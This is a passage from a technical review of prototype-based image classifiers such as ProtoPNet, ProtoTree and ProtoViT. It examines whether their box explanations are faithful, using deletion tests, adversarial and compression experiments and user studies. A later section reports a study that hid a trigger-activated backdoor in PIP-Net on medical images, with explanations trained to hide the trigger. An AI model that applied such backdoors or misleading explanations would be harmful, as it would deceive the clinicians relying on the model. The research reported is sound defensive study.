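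They add that ProtoPNet's logarithm breaks linearity, the axiom that the attributions for a weighted sum of models should equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. This objection is weaker than the others because it depends on treating the distance as the quantity to be explained. The original ProtoPNet enlarges the map of similarity scores, and the logit is a weighted sum of those scores.

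Wolf and colleagues designed the filters to shift everything in one direction. Their proof therefore establishes that the boxes aren't guaranteed to mark the pixels that matter, but not how far off they are in trained networks. Similarly, a receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a vector, including those whose effect is tiny, so it doesn't show how much each pixel matters. Experiments are needed to measure both.

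### Deleting the pixels that the map ranks highest

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran a deletion test on single similarity scores. They removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image, and measured how much of the score remained at the original grid position. They stopped at 2%, about 1,000 pixels, to keep the altered photographs close to normal ones.

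They compared the enlarged map with two attribution methods that trace a score back through the network's layers. SmoothGrad averages the slope of the score with respect to each pixel over several noisy copies of the photograph. The version they used also multiplies this average by the pixel's value. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) designed the other method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that*. PRP divides the score among the pixels layer by layer.

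*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a shorter paper by the same team, adds a random map for comparison. The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained during deletion on test photographs. A lower fraction means the map marked more of the pixels that mattered to the score.

| Network | Photographs | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random map |
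|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The enlarged map did worse than both attribution methods in every row, but the gap varied greatly. On cropped birds, the map was much better than chance and not far behind PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, because a highlighted region is likely to fall on a bird that fills the frame. For ProtoTree on uncropped birds, the map was barely better than chance.

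The rows for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree aren't directly comparable, because the two networks convert distance into similarity with different formulas. If deletion raises the squared distance from 0 to 0.01, ProtoPNet's score falls by half, from 9.21 to 4.61. ProtoTree's score, which is e to the power of minus the squared distance, falls by only 1%.

The same difference complicates another of their results. They extended the deletion to 10% of the image, using PRP to rank the pixels. With ResNet-50, the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes on their own training photographs fell below a fifth of their original value before 2% of the pixels were deleted. With VGG-19, or with ProtoTree, this took about 7%. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas because all classes share them, but ProtoTree's less steep formula would also produce a gap in this direction.

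Both ProtoPNets use the same formula, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference is also the opposite of what one would expect from the theoretical receptive fields, since VGG-19 has the smaller one. Carmichael and colleagues' claim that prototypes "localize to the entire image" is correct in that every pixel can influence a match, but it is misleading because a small part of the photograph can evidently have most of the influence.

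### False alarms and missed artefacts

A box on a branch or a patch of sky suggests that the network has learned to recognise the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues checked how often this is true, using the bird outlines in CUB-200-2011. They took the 2% of pixels that each method ranked highest and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs appeared to be background. With SmoothGrad, the figures were 8.7% and 14.5%. With PRP, they were 0.5% of prototypes (a single one) and 0.5% of patches. If PRP is right, nearly all the apparent background bias came from how the enlarged map draws matches. But PRP accounted for only part of ProtoTree's scores in the table above, and SmoothGrad's figures were higher, so ProtoTree may still depend somewhat on the background.

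In ProtoPNet with VGG-19, however, 15.4% of the prototypes appeared to be background in the enlarged map, and 10% still did in the PRP map. Since the better map did not remove this bias, the network probably does use the background for some prototypes.

The drawing can also hide a problem with what the model has learned. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on a set of photographs in which some horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the enlarged map highlighted the lower left of the photograph, which contained both grass and the watermark text. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) put most of the relevance on the text.

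They then created an artefact of their own by adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The trained network recognised all the test stop signs that had the square but only 6.5% of those without it. The heat maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might respond to the square. Removing both lowered accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm that they did.

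Gautam and colleagues then retrained the final layer with the other eight prototypes unchanged. Accuracy on signs with the square went back up to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes therefore also carried information about the square, although their heat maps had barely shown it. A developer who trusted the maps would have deleted two prototypes and wrongly believed the problem was solved.

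In another version, only half of the training signs had the square. The PRP maps for a test sign highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though less strongly for three. The enlarged maps marked wider areas near the square.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues use "spatial misalignment" to mean that a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the highlighted region. To measure it, they take the prototype with the highest score in a test photograph and draw its box. They then change only the pixels outside the box, using the score's gradient to lower the score as much as possible in 40 small steps. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

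They report four measures:

- **Prototypical part Location Change (PLC)** is 100% minus the overlap of the old and new boxes as a percentage of their combined area.
- **Prototypical part Activation Change (PAC)** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- **Prototypical part Rank Change (PRC)** is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now score higher than it.
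- **Accuracy change** is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

The results below are for CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
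| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

Every network's score depended partly on pixels outside the box. In ProtoPNet the score fell by about a quarter on average. A fall of that size would take the clay-coloured sparrow's best match from 3.95 to 3.02, still well above the 1.45 of the Brewer's sparrow prototype. The search is designed to find the worst possible change, so the figures don't estimate the effect of an ordinary change of background. However, the box at the 90th percentile is larger than the original one. With the original box, the search would have more pixels to alter and could lower the score at least as much.

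TesNet was the most robust on the three measures that concern the prototype, although ProtoPool lost slightly less accuracy. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without the special terms in its training loss, and it stayed about as robust. They concluded that its robustness probably comes from its similarity function, which projects each latent vector onto the prototype and doesn't use the logarithm of a distance.

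If so, part of TesNet's advantage in PAC may be a matter of scale, because the same shift in a latent vector changes a steep score more than a flat one. PAC is also not reliable on its own. ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12.1 points, more than any other network's.

The results also depended on the backbone. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet's score fell by 7.0% instead of 23.7%, and its rank change was 1.2 instead of 13.5. Sacha and colleagues think VGG's narrower receptive field is the likely reason. On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet's score fell by 28.4%, and its accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 78.1%.

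### Better maps for a trained network

PRP answers the complaint that the enlarged map ignores the network's layers. It treats the similarity score as a quantity of relevance and divides it up on the way back to the pixels:

1. All the relevance goes to the grid position with the highest score, because only that position affects the logit.
2. The numbers in that position's feature vector share it. Each share is proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between that number and the corresponding number in the prototype, so the closest matches get the most.
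3. In each earlier layer, a unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, a unit with a relevance of 8 passes back 6 and 2. PRP ignores negative contributions.
4. A special rule for the first layer, which allows for the range of possible pixel values, distributes the relevance over the photograph.

Some of these rules are conventions. In the second step, two numbers that match because both are close to zero get as much credit as two that match on a strong feature. An exact match gets about a hundred times the credit of one that is off by 0.1. Guided backpropagation, which failed the weight-randomisation test, also discards negative values. The case for PRP therefore depends on experiments such as the deletion tests.

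PRP did not do better in all of those experiments. Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by each map. For a shortened ResNet-18, the prototype's score recovered after 25.4% of the pixels were restored with PRP and 96.8% with the enlarged map. For a shortened ResNet-50, it recovered only after all the pixels were restored with PRP and 97.8% with the enlarged map.

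PRP takes little computation because it needs no retraining. Xu-Darme and colleagues found it about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the published code works only with ResNet backbones.

Wolf and colleagues instead aimed to satisfy the axioms with ProtoPFaith, which estimates Shapley values for each prototype's distance by passing averages and variances through the network rather than single images. This approximation treats the latent numbers as independent, so the axioms hold exactly only for the true Shapley values, not for the estimates.

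To compare the maps, they took each prototype on its own training photograph, where the distance is zero, and set the highest-ranked pixels to zero one after another. Their score reflects how far the distance rises. Without the minus sign they put in front of it, the score on birds with a ResNeXt-50 backbone was 0.0004 for the enlarged map and 3.72 for ProtoPFaith. On dogs the scores were 0.0018 and 1.85, and on chest X-rays 0.0014 and 8.82. ProtoPFaith's score was more than 1,000 times the enlarged map's in all eight networks they tested.

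Such ratios exaggerate the practical difference. Shapley values measure what happens when a baseline value replaces a pixel, so a test that replaces pixels with a fixed value suits them. Xu-Darme and colleagues, who also deleted the highest-ranked pixels, found much smaller gaps between the enlarged map and the other maps. The same map did worse in both tests, but the factor of 1,000 came from only one of them.

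ProtoPFaith took about 90 minutes per image on a fast graphics processor, and it requires a ProtoPNet trained without the logarithm. Its maps are also harder to read. For birds, they usually cover the head and body along with much of the background, so there is no small patch to cut out and show beside the prototype. But they can still reveal when a box is misleading. On the chest X-rays, the enlarged maps of the pneumonia prototypes mostly highlighted the background, while ProtoPFaith highlighted parts of the lungs and general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

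### Networks built or trained to make the box right

A better map shows the dependence on distant pixels but does not reduce it. Carmichael and colleagues remove that dependence by limiting the receptive field. Their network, PixPNet, takes its latent grid from an earlier layer of the backbone or uses a shallower backbone. They calculate exactly which pixels can affect each latent vector and show that region as the match. In the heat map, each pixel gets the highest score of any vector it can affect.

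The architecture guarantees that no pixel outside the displayed region can change that vector's score. There is no such guarantee about pixels within the region, where the score may depend on the beak, the eye or the leaf behind them.

Restricting the receptive field makes PixPNet less accurate. On uncropped bird photographs, it reached 75.3% accuracy with a mean receptive field of 9.7% of the image, about the area of a square 70 pixels wide. Accuracy rose to 79.8% with a field of 52.5%, and to 81.8% with a field of 100%. Carmichael and colleagues list the most accurate version among the networks that truly localise to object parts, but a field of 100% cannot guarantee that a match depends on only part of the image.

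The versions differ in backbone as well as receptive field, so these figures mix the effects of the two. The backbone can matter a great deal, since with a field of about 15%, a shortened VGG-16 reached 76.4% and a shortened ResNet-18 only 57.2%. Comparisons with older prototype networks are also uncertain, because some of the older accuracies may be too high. Carmichael and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation photographs, but they found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used no validation set, and that ProtoPNet's code let test accuracy influence training.

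Sacha and colleagues keep the large receptive field but train the network not to use most of it. During training, they pass each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out. An added loss term, the alignment loss, penalises any difference between the similarity maps from the two passes. In half of the training photographs, they also cover one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, so that the network learns not to depend on any one part of the scene.

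With both measures at their strongest setting, the fall in ProtoPNet's score under attack shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its location change shrank from 24.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was almost unchanged at 76.5%. The second pass lengthens training by about 40% on average, while the random rectangles add almost no time.

On birds, most of the improvement came from the rectangles, which alone reduced the fall in score to 5.0% and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. For TesNet, Sacha and colleagues got their best overall result without the alignment loss. On Stanford Cars, however, the rectangles alone made almost no difference to ProtoPNet, whose score still fell by 28.3%. Adding the alignment loss reduced the fall to 1.3%. ProtoPool improved little under any setting, and for ProtoTree the strongest setting cut ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%.

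This training doesn't give the kind of guarantee that PixPNet offers. The alignment loss also uses the same 90th-percentile cut-off as the test, so the training closely resembles the test. The low scores are still informative, because the attack searches for harmful patterns that were not used in training, where the hidden pixels were black, grey or random. A developer can run the attack on a finished network to find out how much dependence is left.

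### Whether a post-hoc map undermines the self-explanation

Chen and colleagues wrote that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". PRP, SmoothGrad and ProtoPFaith are post-hoc attribution methods or closely related to them. If a self-explaining classifier needs one of these to show which pixels matter, it seems to have lost its distinction from classifiers that are explained post hoc.

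The enlarged similarity map is post-hoc, because the program calculates it from a trained network's scores and the classification never uses it. Replacing it with PRP still leaves a post-hoc step, but a more careful one, because PRP traces the score through the backbone's weights, which the map does not use. The claim that ProtoPNet explains itself is true only of the step from similarity scores to logit, not of the step from pixels to scores.

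The user must still choose among attribution methods that disagree, a problem that self-explaining networks were meant to avoid. PRP concentrates the evidence in small areas, while ProtoPFaith spreads it over most of the photograph. The axioms support Shapley values, but only for a chosen baseline, and PRP's maps are easier to read. The user cannot tell from the map itself whether it is right.

Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks built on convolutional backbones are "currently not inherently self-explainable". Their main reason is that even a correctly placed box doesn't show that the network compares the two patches in a way people would understand.

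The conclusion about position holds for the networks tested but not for every design. In a PixPNet with a small receptive field, the architecture determines the displayed region, so no attribution method is needed to find it. BagNets also rely on small receptive fields. B-cos layers instead allow a prototype's score to be traced back to the pixels through the network's own arithmetic.

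## Whether the network and a person see the same similarity

The network measures similarity by comparing feature vectors, and nothing in the architecture requires patches with similar vectors to look alike to a person. A user who sees two birds' heads side by side will naturally assume that the similarity score is high because the heads look alike, but this may be wrong even when the boxes are in the right place.

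Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, say ProtoPNet assumes that the network rates two patches as similar if and only if a human would. They argue that the network is not interpretable unless this holds. Pointing to a resemblance to justify a decision can convince only someone who sees it too. A user who doesn't see it would have to make sense of the feature vectors, which come from an ordinary convolutional network and mean nothing to people.

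Even if a network and a person agree about which patches are similar, they may not see the same similarity. Both may match two long orange beaks, the network because of the colour and the person because of the shape. Their judgements would differ only on another beak, such as a short orange one, which the network would match to the first two and the person would not.

### A head that matches a stomach

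Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions of the equivalence on CUB-200-2011, using ProtoPNets with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. They first looked for patches that score high against a prototype but look nothing like it. They started from a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. Then they searched for noise that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach.

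The noise could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little for a person to notice. The search took 40 small steps and altered only the patches involved. In one published example, the head prototype's score for the stomach ended up higher than its earlier score for the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so no one could tell from its answers that the explanations had changed.

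To measure how often such an attack works, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five then scored higher at a new position than at its old one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. These rates don't measure how often a match becomes absurd, because one moved prototype is enough for success and its new position may be close to the old one.

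Adversarial training, which adds noise of this kind to the training photographs, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, more than most users would accept. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising, since carefully designed noise can fool most neural networks. It shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a resemblance, but not how often high scores occur without one in unaltered photographs.

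### Identical photographs with different scores

To test the opposite direction, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, a kind of damage that occurs in practice. It makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people barely see. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the photographs of those species at 20% quality and trained new ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. A developer who collects photographs of different classes from different sources could end up with a similar dataset.

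They then compared the scores of compressed and original versions of test photographs of the compressed species. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without the compression. The scores didn't all fall by the same proportion, so the best-matching prototypes often differed between the two versions.

| Backbone | Accuracy with the same 100 species compressed (%) | Accuracy with no compression (%) |
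|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the entire loss came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression traces to tell one half of the species from the other. The explanations did not reveal this, because they showed users only one bird's head beside another.

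Hoffmann and colleagues also tried compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species. This made the scores much steadier but did not eliminate the problem. They say that both of their remedies reduce accuracy, but this one reduced it only slightly. On uncompressed photographs, the new networks were between 76.3% and 77.7% accurate, at most 1.9 points below ProtoPNets trained in the usual way. The remedy requires the developer to know in advance which invisible difference to look for. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where a user can't easily tell a sensible match from a senseless one.

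### Unintelligible or unfaithful

These experiments show that the network measures similarity differently from a person. Whether they also show that the explanation is unfaithful depends on what the explanation is meant to describe.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine a similar problem in text classifiers that work in two stages. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor chooses the class from those words alone. The selector could determine the class by itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. A reader would then suppose that the meaning of the words mattered, although only their position did. Researchers had accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor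 had no other input.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To check whether it was a realistic danger, they trained a separate program to guess a classifier's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one classifier of film reviews, the program was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the classifier used the positions, but nothing in the classifier's design prevented it from doing so. They distinguish the chain of causes in the model from the human-like intentions that people read into it, and argue that a good explanation has to get both right.

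A ProtoPNet explanation is easy to misread in a similar way. Apart from errors in drawing the box, it correctly shows which patches matched and with what score. But the viewer infers that the score is high because the two heads look alike, and nothing in the calculation supports that inference.

If the explanation consists only of the patches and the score, a strange match does not make it unfaithful. The explanation correctly reported that the stomach scored higher than the head. It failed because the match was unintelligible to people.

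With the compressed photographs, however, the explanation is unfaithful if it includes the claim that the shared look of the heads caused the score. Removing the compression left the heads looking almost the same, but the score collapsed, so the claim was false. ProtoPNet's slogan, "this looks like that", encourages the claim because it presents the resemblance as the reason for the decision.

The distinction matters to users because they can notice that something is odd when a match is unintelligible, but not when it looks sensible and has a hidden cause. It also matters to developers, who have to change what the network learns to fix unintelligible matches but can correct a false claim about the cause by testing the cause and reporting the result.

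### Bird species recognised by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) created an extreme mismatch between the similarity a network computes and the similarity a person sees by giving a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network whose backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four patch vectors, and its highest possible similarity score is 4.

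Baniecki and Biecek first trained the network on birds as usual. They then ran the photographs from Stanford Cars through it and replaced each bird prototype with the feature vectors of the car patches most similar to it. Finally, they fine-tuned the last layer to suit the new scores. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species that do not appear in CUB-200-2011. The table gives the accuracy on the 200 bird species, averaged over five runs.

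| Backbone | Original bird prototypes (%) | Prototypes from other birds (%) | Prototypes from cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best backbone, the switch to cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the main reason for recognising a least auklet was the similarity of its eye to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched birds to cars of the same colour.

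Baniecki and Biecek's experiment supports the claim that a prototype network's high accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes mean anything to a person. A similarity score measures how close an image lies to a fixed point in the feature space, and 2,000 such scores carry a lot of information about the image wherever the points are. The final layer can then learn which combinations of scores go with which species, much as a navigator can find a ship's position from its distances to several landmarks, whatever the landmarks look like. Baniecki and Biecek draw the broader conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". But they deliberately replaced the original bird prototypes, so their experiment doesn't show that those prototypes were meaningless.

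The altered network's explanation is also correct in a narrow sense, because the network did compare the bird's eye with the headlight. Nobody would be fooled by a headlight, but prototypes from the right kind of object could mislead people, who readily find a resemblance whether or not it caused the score.

In a second attack, Baniecki and Biecek hid a backdoor in PIP-Net. They fine-tuned the network so that a small trigger patch in a corner of a medical image switched its answer, for instance from benign to malignant. They also trained it either to leave the explanation unchanged or to show convincing evidence for the new answer. Across two datasets and three backbones, the trigger changed the answer for 75% to 97% of images. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 6.4 points.

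When the attack worked as intended, the boxes marked a plausible part of the skin or bone and left out the trigger, which had caused the change. The explanation was therefore unfaithful. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not have exposed the backdoor either, because none of the images used to illustrate them contained a trigger. The attacker needs control over the training, so the danger is with models from untrusted sources.

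### Testing which visual feature a prototype responds to

If the pictures don't show why two patches match, a developer can find out by changing one visual feature at a time. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, did this for ProtoPNet with five features:

- **Hue:** they shifted all the colours, which turns a blue bird purple.
- **Saturation:** they averaged the photograph with a grey version of itself.
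- **Contrast:** they averaged every pixel with the photograph's mean grey value.
- **Shape:** they warped the photograph along a wave.
- **Texture:** they smoothed away fine detail with a noise filter.

A feature's importance is how much the similarity score at the same position drops after the change. If a prototype scores 4.0 on the original photograph, 2.5 after the shift in hue and 3.9 after the warping, hue has an importance of 1.5 and shape 0.1.

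To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these drops over all the training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original score. The weighting matters because most photographs don't contain the relevant part. Suppose there were only one other photograph, and its score stayed at 0.5 whatever was changed. The importance of hue would be 0.75 with a plain average but 1.33 with the weighted one.

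They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone and an accuracy of 78.3%. One prototype showed webbed feet, which a person would probably recognise by their shape. Hue was far more important than shape to the network, and the closest matches from other species were birds with red feet. Another prototype seemed to be about a red eye, but hue mattered little there, and the prototype also matched black-eyed birds that had the same light and dark stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour because of its dotted texture, contrast and shape.

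The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes, while saturation and contrast mattered only moderately. Prototypes of the same species that looked nearly identical usually relied on the same features, but a few relied on different ones, and a user looking at the pictures could not tell those prototypes apart.

This method directly tests whether a visible feature causes the score, so it gives the most relevant kind of evidence about the claim that "this looks like that". If its results appear beside the picture, readers can see that the network matched the feet by colour. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could instead describe the resemblance in words, but they warn that the model would describe what it detects in the picture, which may not be what the classifier used.

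The method has limits. The five changes overlap, since smoothing away texture can also blur a shape. The method can only reveal features that somebody thought of changing, and Nauta and colleagues did not include compression traces. They also set the strength of each change so that all five shifted the feature vectors by the same average distance. This makes prototypes easier to compare with each other, but it makes the scores a poor guide to whether the network as a whole relies more on colour than on texture.

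One of their statistical checks is also doubtful. They report very small p-values from a t-test as proof that the importance scores don't differ between training and test photographs, but small p-values in that test normally indicate a difference.

### Whether a prototype stays on the same body part

A person who sees a prototype of a wing expects it to match wings in other photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, checked automatically whether prototypes match consistently in this way, using CUB-200-2011's labels for the positions of 15 body parts. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, they centred a 72-by-72-pixel box on the best match and recorded which labelled parts fell inside.

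A prototype is consistent if the same part lies inside its box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases, averaged over the prototypes, in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the photograph. These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone.

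| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency, the percentage of its prototypes that consistently matched a single body part, ranged from 15.1 to 31.6. A redesign by Huang and colleagues raised consistency with ResNet-34 to 70.6.

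They report that the more accurate networks generally have more consistent and more stable prototypes, and take this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. The pattern is clear in the table, but some of their other results don't fit it. Among the ProtoPNets, the one with a VGG-19 backbone had the most consistent prototypes and tied for the lowest accuracy. Five ProtoTrees combined, with a better-trained backbone, reached an accuracy of 87.2% with a consistency of only 16.8, so a network can evidently classify birds well with inconsistent prototypes.

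Both scores also depend on how the matching region is drawn. Huang and colleagues centre their box on the peak of the enlarged similarity map, which can lie far from the pixels that produced the similarity score. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the map. The stability test is strict because it counts a shift of a few pixels as a failure if it brings one more labelled part into the box.

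Consistency also does not establish that a person would understand the match. A prototype that always matches the head would pass the test even if compression artifacts there produced its score. People could easily understand a prototype that responds to red anywhere on a bird, yet it would fail.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, extends the idea beyond a single species. It starts from a region that shows one part, such as a wheel, and tests whether a model's description of that region retrieves the same part from images of other categories. This also measures whether a concept keeps to one part, but not which visual feature it responds to.

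### What people make of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first user studies of ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. It also covers GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network. The researchers recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 50 for each of 19 studies. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In the main studies, the researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

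In the agreement task, a participant saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, a participant saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class that seemed correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds, and its last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

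| Explanation | Accepted the prediction when it was right (%) | Accepted it when it was wrong (%) | Picked the correct class out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. On ImageNet photographs, they accepted 64.4% of BagNet's wrong predictions, almost as many as the 66.0% of right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes. Their study can't show how much the explanations added to people's trust, because no group judged the predictions without seeing any explanations. Some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right.

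ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat. People accepted its right predictions 19.6 points more often than its wrong ones, the widest gap of the four, and they picked the correct class about twice as often as they would have by guessing. GradCAM did better still in the distinction task when the model was right, although it is not built into the classifier. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM, about the level of guessing, and to 32.0% with BagNet.

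BagNet also shows that a faithful explanation can be hard to use. It predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so a person would only need to pick the reddest of four maps to identify its prediction. Participants who tried to name its prediction for birds succeeded only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps for the top classes looked too much alike.

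Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings had practically no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, where a negative value would indicate agreement. Neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), and they concluded that people and the network judge similarity differently. But these p-values are what one would get from only ten ranks, and with so few, even moderate agreement could fail to reach significance. The evidence for a difference is therefore much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

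The participants still valued explanations. They would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for covering only two prototype networks, asking for ratings on a scale that people may interpret differently, and showing rectangles that could include much more than the matching area. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of ImageNet animals. They outlined the exact area of high similarity and asked simpler questions, again on Mechanical Turk. Participants had to pass a qualifying test.

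In one experiment, people saw 1,304 pairs of prototypes from two networks and chose which prototype in each pair marked a relevant and identifying part of the object. They could also choose both or neither. In another, they saw 1,984 pairs of matches, each match being a prototype and the patch it matched, and chose the matches that showed similar things. As a baseline, Davoodi and colleagues used ACE, which groups similar pieces of images without classifying them.

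In the last experiment, people saw a network's ten best-matching prototypes with their relative scores and class numbers, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They judged 607 such explanations.

| Method | Prototypes judged good (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Network's answer guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
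| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE (baseline) | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |

People agreed with fewer than half of each network's matches, and the best network's agreement rate was only 12 points above the baseline. People found ProtoTree's and TesNet's prototypes sensible on their own but were not convinced by the matches. A prototype showing a beak, for example, is easy to understand even if the network matches it to a tail.

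The high figures in the last column don't contradict this. People could guess the network's answer without looking at the pictures, by noting which class number appeared most often and with the highest scores. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only those images for which the ten best prototypes gave the same answer as the full set. Just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met that condition. The column therefore shows only that people can follow the final sum when it is short.

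These user studies measure whether people recognise the resemblance and whether it helps them judge the answer, though no user study can establish faithfulness. The results are poor on both counts, and those on the matches agree with what Hoffmann and colleagues found by altering photographs.

Davoodi and colleagues noticed one reason for the mismatch. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, yet the prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. Training rewards a network for placing an image closer to the prototype of the right class than to those of the wrong ones. A patch can meet that condition without resembling the right prototype, as long as it resembles the others even less. Training doesn't favour resemblance as people see it unless the developer adds something that does.

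## Later prototype networks and what they changed

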